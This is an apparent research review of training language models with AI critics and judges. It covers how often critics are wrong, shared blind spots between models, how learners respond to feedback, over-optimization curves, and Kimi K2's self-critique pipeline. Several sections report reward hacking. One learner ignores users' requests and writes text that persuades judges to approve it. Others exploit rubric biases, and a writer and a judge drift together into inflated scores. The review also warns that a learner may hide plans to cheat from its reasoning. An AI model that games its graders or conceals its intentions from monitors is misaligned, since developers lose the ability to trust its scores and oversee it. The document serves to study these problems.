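A critic trained on the results of revisions still makes mistakes, and some harm the learner more than others. It might miss a fault by approving the $48 answer, or invent one by objecting to the correct answer of $50 on the grounds that the discount applies to the sale price. It might also reject $48 for a wrong reason, such as that 40 × 1.2 isn't 48, or make a trivial complaint, such as that the answer should have two decimal places.

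When the learner revises or trains on the text, the objection to 40 × 1.2 directs it to a correct multiplication and leaves the mistaken method in place. Trivial complaints usually do less damage, but they can make a serious objection easy to miss.

CriticGPT is one of many critics that invent faults. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which deals with factual errors in peer reviews, gives a real example of a review comment that wrongly reports a baseline as missing from the paper. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines the mistakes frontier models made when checking work against lists of requirements. The models added requirements that were not on the list, such as specific wording, and GPT-5.4 did this often on coding tasks. They also sometimes accepted fragmentary evidence as proof that a requirement was met, and so missed faults.

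In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a critic fine-tuned on flawed critiques learns their flaws. They collected critiques from four models and split them into units that each allege one flaw. GPT-4 then sorted the units into seven quality categories and combined the accurate ones into a single critique. The researchers didn't let the four models discuss their critiques because the models easily swayed one another in preliminary tests.

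### How the learner's error rate changes the value of an objection

The share of a critic's objections that are right depends on the learner as well as the critic. If e is the share of responses that are wrong, c the share of wrong responses the critic catches, and f the share of correct responses it objects to, then

share of objections that are right = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·f).

Suppose the critic catches 80% of wrong responses and objects to 10% of correct ones. This is what happens with 1,000 responses:

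| Wrong responses | Right objections | False objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The critic is equally good in all three rows. It would look reliable in a test where half the responses are wrong, but when the learner errs 2% of the time, six out of seven of its objections are false. To keep 47% of its objections right with that learner, the critic would have to object to fewer than 2% of correct responses instead of 10%.

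False objections can also outweigh the benefit of correct ones. Suppose the learner gives 1,000 responses and revises whenever the critic objects, repairing 40% of the wrong responses and spoiling 2% of the correct ones. If 100 responses are wrong, it repairs 40 and spoils 18, a net gain of 22. If only 20 are wrong, it repairs 8 and spoils about 20, a net loss of about 12.

Developers can often catch more faults if they accept more false objections. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest to find. The models caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types, while the rate of false objections to sound reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% of them but raised the rate of false objections to 50%. If 10% of a learner's responses had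 omissions, switching from the second prompt to the third would catch 11 more faults per 1,000 responses and add 270 false objections.

False alarms can also depend on how much of the work a critic sees. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the overseers miss more errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts missed errors and false alarms together.

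### What critique benchmarks score

Most benchmarks measure only some of these errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a critic reads a frontier model's solution to a recent open-ended mathematics question and marks each step as right or wrong, or finds the first error. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions. The researchers tested 29 critics and process reward models, which score individual steps. A few did well, but most of the open models did worse than the closed ones. One process reward model scored 78.3 on an older benchmark and 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. That model doesn't write critiques, but the drop is a reason not to trust results on easier mathematics. A critic could also score well by picking the right step, even if it explained the error badly.

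*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right. This penalizes misleading explanations, at least when the model acts on them. But as in critic training, a bad critique gets full credit if the model ignores it and solves the problem from scratch.

*MMPCBench* (2026) comes closer to separating the errors. It gives a model a flawed question and scores whether the model detects the flaw, how precisely it diagnoses the cause, and how useful its remedy is. However, it tests flawed questions, not flawed responses. A panel of three models does the scoring, and it agreed with human annotators on 78% of a sample of 180, so some of the measured errors may be the panel's own.

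A test in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives an idea of how much current models miss. It used 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the records, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. A single such review had an F1 score of 28.6%, where F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. The scoring compares locations and keywords, so a valid complaint about an unplanted flaw earns no credit, and the reviews' true quality is probably somewhat higher.

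These tests use different tasks and scores, so their results can't be combined into one error rate for current critics. They show that even recent models miss many faults.

### Blind spots that critics share

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that a model reviewing its own answers misses the same kinds of errors it makes when answering. In the study, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

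Earlier studies had reported that self-correction helped, but they used the reference answers to stop the process once the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Part of the difference comes from base rates, since GPT-4 started with about nine wrong answers it could fix and 191 correct ones it could spoil. But base rates can't explain all of it. GPT-3.5 started with about 76% of its answers right on both a mathematics test and a common-sense test, and after one round its accuracy fell by less than a point in mathematics and by almost 38 points in common sense. These models are old, and an 8-billion-parameter model has since learned from its own critiques with Critique-GRPO.

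A critic from another developer might be expected to have different blind spots. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In a simple version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

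Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison paired only models from different developers. Judges also favoured models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% compared with 41% on the multiple-choice version). This preference remained for all nine judges after correcting for accuracy.

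Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. This suggests that a weak critic can help a strong learner if the two have learned different things. But the results are correlations, and the study measured the similarity of the models' mistakes with multiple-choice questions, which might miss knowledge that a written critique would reveal.

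Newer results mostly point the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that error correlation is substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges is

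n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation),

which for these three is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. A developer who accepts a label only when all three agree therefore has much less evidence than the number of votes suggests. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would matter more for judges that disagree with only about 8% of them.

Weaker judges made different mistakes from the frontier judges, with an average error correlation of 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size to 3.8 and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three judges from different developers reached 93.3% without any small models, so more independent errors don't always make up for lower accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even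 between language models and a different kind of judge model.

In the rubric study, however, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of those either makes, judges with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors would overlap by about 42%. The difference is therefore probably real, and how often models make the same errors may depend heavily on the task.

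Song's experiment comes closest to testing written critiques. Replacing one of the two Claude reviews with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share of planted errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The data also have problems. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the remaining Claude records lack the model's raw output. Planted errors can't directly show whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

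### How learners respond to critiques

Even a correct critique helps only if the learner acts on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Feedback Friction*, 2025) tested this with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution. A filter masked any mention of the final answer in the feedback. The models receiving the feedback, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, had up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer.

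With the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, even though they could have tried the others.

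Another model classified why the Claude models never solved some problems. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the dataset and model, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. "Resistance" is a little misleading, because it seems to cover any failure to use the feedback properly. A model that understands a critique and then makes another arithmetic mistake might count as resistant. Overconfidence, familiarity with the topic and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain the failures. It helped to rule out answers the model had already tried, but not enough to close the gap.

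Smaller learners more often fail to use correct feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in naturalistic examples with feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without, so it gained more but still failed on almost half of the problems.

Learners also accept false criticism. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 changed a math answer after reviewing its own work, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. They conclude that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning. Because the critiques were the model's own, the experiment doesn't show how often a learner would accept a false critique from another model.

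Resistance to correction can therefore protect a learner as well as hold it back. A learner that adopted every correction would benefit fully from the right ones, but it would also spoil every correct answer that the critic wrongly objected to. To tell right corrections from wrong ones, the learner needs some of the judgement that developers want the critic to supply.

The effect of false critiques on a learner's weights is harder to isolate. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, learners improved less when the critic lost its privileged information. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, poor critiques made some reward models less accurate. Neither experiment varied only whether the critiques were true.

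### A weak critic for a stronger learner

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask whether a critic can help a learner that is better at the task than the critic. They argue that it may be enough for a weak critic to point out a missing condition or a case that needs checking, as long as the critique doesn't mislead. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or find every error, in their view.

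They first tested this without any training. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) answered a question, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) critiqued the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The questions came from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in one attempt and in 16 attempts.

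| What Phi-4 reads before revising | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it doesn't revise | 50.51 | 83.84 | 61.61 | 77.82 |
| A critique of that answer | 51.99 | 90.40 | 72.11 | 90.76 |
| A critique chosen as one of the best | 51.52 | 92.42 | 73.81 | 90.94 |
| A critique chosen at random | 51.99 | 87.37 | 71.29 | 88.54 |
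| A critique chosen as one of the worst | 51.52 | 83.33 | 68.29 | 87.99 |

The gain of 10.5 points on IFEval is large. Phi-4's single revised answer succeeded more often than two independent attempts without critiques, which solved only 67.99% of the tasks even though success on either attempt counted. On GPQA, the gain at one attempt was only 1.5 points. The much larger gain at 16 attempts is less useful than it looks, because a user would still have to know which answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, a critique can also raise the score at 16 attempts just by making the model vary its answers.

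To study the quality of critiques, Jin and colleagues picked one critique per question and gave it to Phi-4 with every one of its first answers. The best critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA at 16 attempts, Phi-4 scored half a point lower with the worst critiques than with no critique, and 8.6 points higher with the best. A misleading critique can therefore cancel the whole benefit, but there is only slight evidence that it does harm, since half a point is a single question.

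On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score at 16 attempts by about ten points. Much of that gain may come from Phi-4 rereading the instructions, which it might have done without a critic. The experiment has no condition in which Phi-4 revises without a critique, so it can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of the critique. With one attempt there is only one critique, so the best, random and worst choices should be the same, but their IFEval scores range from 68.3% to 73.8%. Either the selection worked differently from the description or the scores vary by several points between runs.

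A similar test paired Qwen3-8B with the weaker Qwen3-1.7B on 60 competition problems. The larger model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a difference of two problems.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model so that it would no longer need the critic. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model critiques them, and the strong model revises. The method keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful by a rubric. It then trains the strong model by self-distillation with the reverse KL loss, and after each round the updated model writes new answers and gets new critiques. Agrawal and colleagues showed that self-distillation with this loss does not guarantee improvement, even when the teacher is better.

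Phi-4 trained on 2,500 instructions, and its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%, finishing at 68.69%. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 129 GPQA science questions with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the researchers tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after the sixth round but fell to 39.26% by the tenth, and the training loss rose throughout. The headline gain of 4.5 points comes from the best of ten checks on the same test questions, and the final gain was only one point. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques don't always provide good supervision for reasoning that has to be right at every step.

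The check on revisions is a bigger problem for the claim about weak oversight. It requires a reference answer or a program that can recognize a correct response, which a weak supervisor is supposed to lack. A developer who had the answers could also reward correct responses directly, and the reported training results don't include a comparison with that method. Without the check, misleading critiques would get into the training data. A fairer test would let the weak model, or a person who doesn't know the answers, decide which critiques to keep.

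## Stress tests in which the learner is optimized against the critic

Researchers usually measure a critic's error rate on responses from learners that weren't trained against it. The rate can change once the critic's approval becomes the reward. On a problem the learner can't solve, training can reinforce only the wrong answers that the critic mistakenly approves. Suppose a learner gets the shirt problem wrong in all four attempts, but the critic approves one because it includes a confident, mistaken check. A verifier would give all four a reward of 0, and the learner would learn nothing from them. The critic gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the persuasive wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely.

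A mistake that affects one response in a thousand hardly lowers a critic's measured accuracy, but after training the same mistake may affect most responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner raises its score by exploiting a judge's errors instead of improving.

### The over-optimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the standard description of how this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized responses against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

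The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the learner writes n responses and the reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the learner's usual ones. Gao and colleagues found that, relative to the starting point,

true quality = d(α − βd).

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero when d = 10. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 responses and 3.2 for 60,000, the most used in the experiments. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses. A decline within the tested range therefore requires a larger β, relative to α, than in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

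For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher true quality. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

The decline suggests that the reward model's errors become larger or more systematic as responses become less like those it was trained on. Random errors alone wouldn't explain it. If the score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall.

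Methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

### Model judges as the only reward

Gao and colleagues' reward models output only a number. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used language models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. Each judge received a solution without the reference answer and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The learner's reward came from the probability the judge assigned to "yes, the answer is correct". The table shows results, in per cent, on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

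| Source of the reward | Accepted, 0.5B learner | Correct, 0.5B learner | Accepted, 1.5B learner | Correct, 1.5B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Reference answers | – | 33 → 32 | – | 61 → 65 |

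With every judge, acceptance rose while accuracy stayed about the same or fell. In one example, a learner did every step correctly until it had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

The last row supports using a verifier as an anchor. On a larger set of 500 problems, training on reference answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter learner's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller learner gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so the judge may have had little to do with that learner's lack of progress. The falls in accuracy are harder to explain without the judges, since they occurred only when judges were used.

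Wang also tested the idea that hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the learner. Hacking seemed to depend more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, but 12 pairings of judge and learner were too few to separate the two explanations. Only one of the judges was smaller than its learner, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak critics of strong learners.

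### Rubrics

Mathematical answers can be checked without a model judge. For tasks without verifiable answers, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have a model decide which ones the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models that played no part in training as a reference panel.

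Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. As the learner trained, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria its judge newly marked as met that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

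On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the learner with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The learner with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as marking a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part. If a developer combined the two judges, both might miss many of the same faults.

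*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in a rubric judge, each a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The learner, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of eight settings. Training with an unbiased judge raised the learner's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

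The learner began exploiting the biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It generally found them sooner if the rewarded feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones, probably because ordinary learning then reinforced the feature too. Training can also reinforce an exploit only after the learner has produced it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one model learned to exploit a planted flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 answers that did so. Another produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

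A developer might therefore be able to predict some failures by studying the learner before training. With a similar aim, *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a learner would exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training. This can only help with the exploits that the simulation finds.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a difficult version of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, and narrowed the gap between those scores and the training judge's. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. It isn't obvious why this helps, because each criterion should keep roughly the same relative weight over many steps. The gains are modest, and they show that varying the criteria reduces hacking without preventing it.

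### Responses that sway the critic

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning resists hacking better than one that only gives a score. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained learners on the smaller judges' scores.

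Every learner trained by a judge without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking. Its own judge gave it close to the highest possible score while its score from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. But learners trained by the best reasoning judges earned very high scores from both their own judge and the gold-standard judge.

The researchers then read roughly 100 responses from the best-scoring learner, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It had learned to ignore users' requests and write text that persuaded judges to approve anyway, and it did this in every response they read. The same text also persuaded GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

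Tests on ordinary responses had not revealed these problems. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge at 89.3, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge given a rubric agreed at 89.7. Learners trained against the first judge misled even the gold-standard judge, while those trained against the second showed ordinary reward hacking.

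These findings also weaken other experiments in which a strong model stands in for people. If Liu and colleagues had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could have the same weakness, but if the learner had fooled the panel, the study would have underestimated the hacking.

Warning the judge about manipulation may not be enough. Liu and colleagues had already included rules against it in the judge's prompt and then tried several stronger versions, but the gold-standard judge still missed the pattern. A developer could also train the critic on responses that have fooled it. Tayal and colleagues report that such training protects language-model agents against only a narrow range of attacks. They also cite a study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested. Those studies concern agents that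 read hostile text, not critics, but a learner in training adapts to its critic in much the same way, so the critic would probably need new examples throughout the learner's training.

### A writer and a judge that drift into agreement

In most of these experiments, the learner never saw the judge's explanation. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied written feedback and had people rate the results. One model played both the writer and the judge. The judge read a college application essay and gave written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and the writer then revised the essay. The model repeated this cycle five times for each of 23 essays written by people. Then 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds scored the essays by the same rubric, with three annotators per essay, without seeing the exchange that produced them.

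With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions continued, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising in only one of the four categories, grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the annotators' scores also rose in the later rounds. Repeated revision was enough to produce the gap between the scores, since no weights changed.

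The gap appeared when the writer and the judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with 23 essays per condition the test could have missed a smaller one. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only the finished essay produced scores close to the annotators'. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the writer and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. Giving the critic a fresh context for every response is therefore a simple precaution, although it doesn't help with errors the critic misses because it shares the writer's weights.

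Training a critic and a learner together could build a similar agreement into their weights. Suppose the critic is rewarded whenever it scores a revision above the first answer. It can increase its reward by making objections that are easy to satisfy, and the learner can increase its own by satisfying them. The critic might request a dollar sign and a clearer layout, and the learner might add them. Both rewards would rise while the answer, $48, stayed wrong. Pan and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but it is indirect evidence.

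An outside score limits this drift. In Li and colleagues' experiments with critics that train alongside the learner, the task environment scored every attempt, so the two models couldn't raise their rewards just by agreeing with each other. Where no such score exists, human labels are needed instead, and they need to cover the learner's recent responses as well as its early ones.

### Meeting the objection and keeping the fault

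A learner can also satisfy a critic without fixing the mistake. If the critic flags multiplying by 1.2, the learner could write "a fifth of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 48", or leave out the working and answer $48. Both responses avoid the flagged step, and a critic that looks for familiar signs of the mistake may approve them.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured something close to this by having the panel compare the medical learner trained by the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained learner on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not. On a seven-point scale, the trained learner's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

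The judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was incomplete. About 90% of its weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. The learner's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize errors or giving such criteria more weight, but they tested neither. Critiques that mostly identify omissions could have the same effect, since the easiest way to satisfy them is to add text.

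The judge's score keeps rising in these cases, so developers need another way to notice the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The learner writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. While the learner is really improving, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

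Human audits are more direct. Liu and colleagues discovered the manipulation by reading responses after strong model judges had missed it, and Pan and colleagues' annotators revealed that the essays had stopped improving. A small audit is enough if the fault is obvious. If 5% of responses have it, reading 59 random ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault were subtle and raters caught it only 27% of the time, as Saunders and colleagues' unassisted raters did with planted flaws, they would need to read about 220 responses for the same chance. Raters should also read the responses before they see any critique, so that the critic can't persuade them too.

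Another precaution is to withhold from the grader the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If the grader penalizes any plan to cheat in this reasoning, the learner may stop writing down the plan and cheat anyway, and developers would lose a warning sign. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if its reasoning states an intention to cheat. Withholding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct pressure to hide such statements, and a separate monitor can still read them.

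The argument is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it, because none of them compares graders that can read the private reasoning with graders that can't. The precaution also limits the feedback a critic can give. If the multiplication by 1.2 appears only in the private reasoning, a critic with access to just the final answer can mark $48 as wrong but can't reliably identify the mistake.

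## Reports from developers who use critics in training

Most of the learners in the experiments so far have fewer than ten billion parameters. Developers' own reports cover much larger models. They are good evidence that a method is practical at that scale, but weaker evidence that it helps, because a new model usually differs from the previous one in its data, its size and many details of its training. To measure what the critic contributed, developers would have to train a second model without it, and few publish such a comparison.

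### How Kimi K2 judges its own responses

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI described one such pipeline in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In mathematics and code, its reward comes from reference answers and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judges its own responses in a loop:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes the model on preference data, some of it public and some its own, so that it starts out as a competent critic.
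2. As the learner, the model writes several responses to a prompt.
3. As the critic, it compares these responses in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
4. The learner trains on the resulting rewards.
5. The learner also attempts tasks with verifiable answers, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the critic.

The core rubrics ask for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and a neutral tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics ban tricks that might win over a judge. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic can weigh the others against its own judgement. The ban on self-justification targets a mild form of the manipulation that Liu and colleagues found, although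 in their experiments, putting rules against manipulation in the judge's prompt didn't stop it.

Only a number reaches the learner. Training minimizes the average over the responses of

( r_i − mean(r) − τ log[ π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ] )²,

where r_i is the reward for response y_i, π_old is the model that wrote the responses, and τ limits how far each update goes. If a response scores 0.3 above the group's mean and τ is 1, its term is smallest when the response becomes e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely as before. The critic could write a page about the response, and only r_i would enter the formula. Moonshot's description of the loop doesn't specify how the pairwise comparisons become r_i, or whether the critic writes out its reasons at all.

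The fifth step is meant to keep the critic from becoming outdated as the learner changes. If the learner answers the shirt problem with $48 in one attempt and $50 in another, and the critic prefers $48, the reference answer shows that the critic is wrong. Moonshot claims that updating the critic on problems like this also improves its judgement where no reference answer exists. This is plausible for an essay that depends on sound reasoning. But mathematics problems provide no evidence about whether a story is dull or a reply too flattering, so the critic's errors of taste could persist through any number of updates.

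Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive recommendation. (Neither of the two published prescriptive rubrics mentions hedging, so the critic's full instructions probably contain more.) A verifier that checks only the final answer wouldn't correct this bias, since it gives a wrong answer 0 whether or not the response expresses doubt.

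Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where users vote in blind comparisons. It also won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but a language model judges those, and Liu and colleagues' manipulative 8-billion-parameter learner scored 89.6% on them. The more than 3,000 user votes are better evidence, but they measure the whole model, and the Kimi K2 report includes no comparison with a version trained without the critic.

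### Other judges in Moonshot's training

Kimi K2's training also uses model judges for narrower jobs:

| Task | What the judge checks | How the verdict affects the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | whether an attempt meets the task's rubric | only successful attempts enter the fine-tuning data |
| Instruction-following | requirements that a program can't check | part of the reward |
| Factual support | whether each factual claim has evidence in the context | part of the reward |
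| Safety | whether a hostile prompt got past the model's safeguards | a success or failure label |

In the first row, the learner imitates the attempts that the judge accepts, including any accepted wrongly. It receives neither a critique nor a score. For instruction-following, Moonshot added a separate check for responses containing a false claim that an instruction was followed.

People still annotate part of the fine-tuning data and some of the mathematics problems, write rubrics and the first set of safety prompts, and hand-pick good examples to keep in the training mix so that the model doesn't forget them. The self-critique loop replaces human judgement of individual responses during reinforcement learning, but people decide beforehand what makes a response good.

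*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the approach to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts. Their training uses generative reward models in addition to verifiable rewards. If a program passes its tests but ignores part of the request, a reward model can give it a lower score than one that follows the request fully. Other criteria include relevance, an appropriate level of detail, and the appearance of what the agent makes. As in Kimi K2, the learner trains on the difference between a response's reward and the group's mean, so it doesn't receive the text of any critique. DeepSeek's generalist reward model also turns its critiques into scores.

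Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder. The small gains from *Rubric Dropout* suggest that varying the criteria helps somewhat, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the reward model fails to detect under every rubric. Here too, the fine-tuning data still includes human annotation. The model's scores on public benchmarks reflect all the changes since Kimi K2 combined.

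### Why OpenAI's code reviewer stays silent about some bugs

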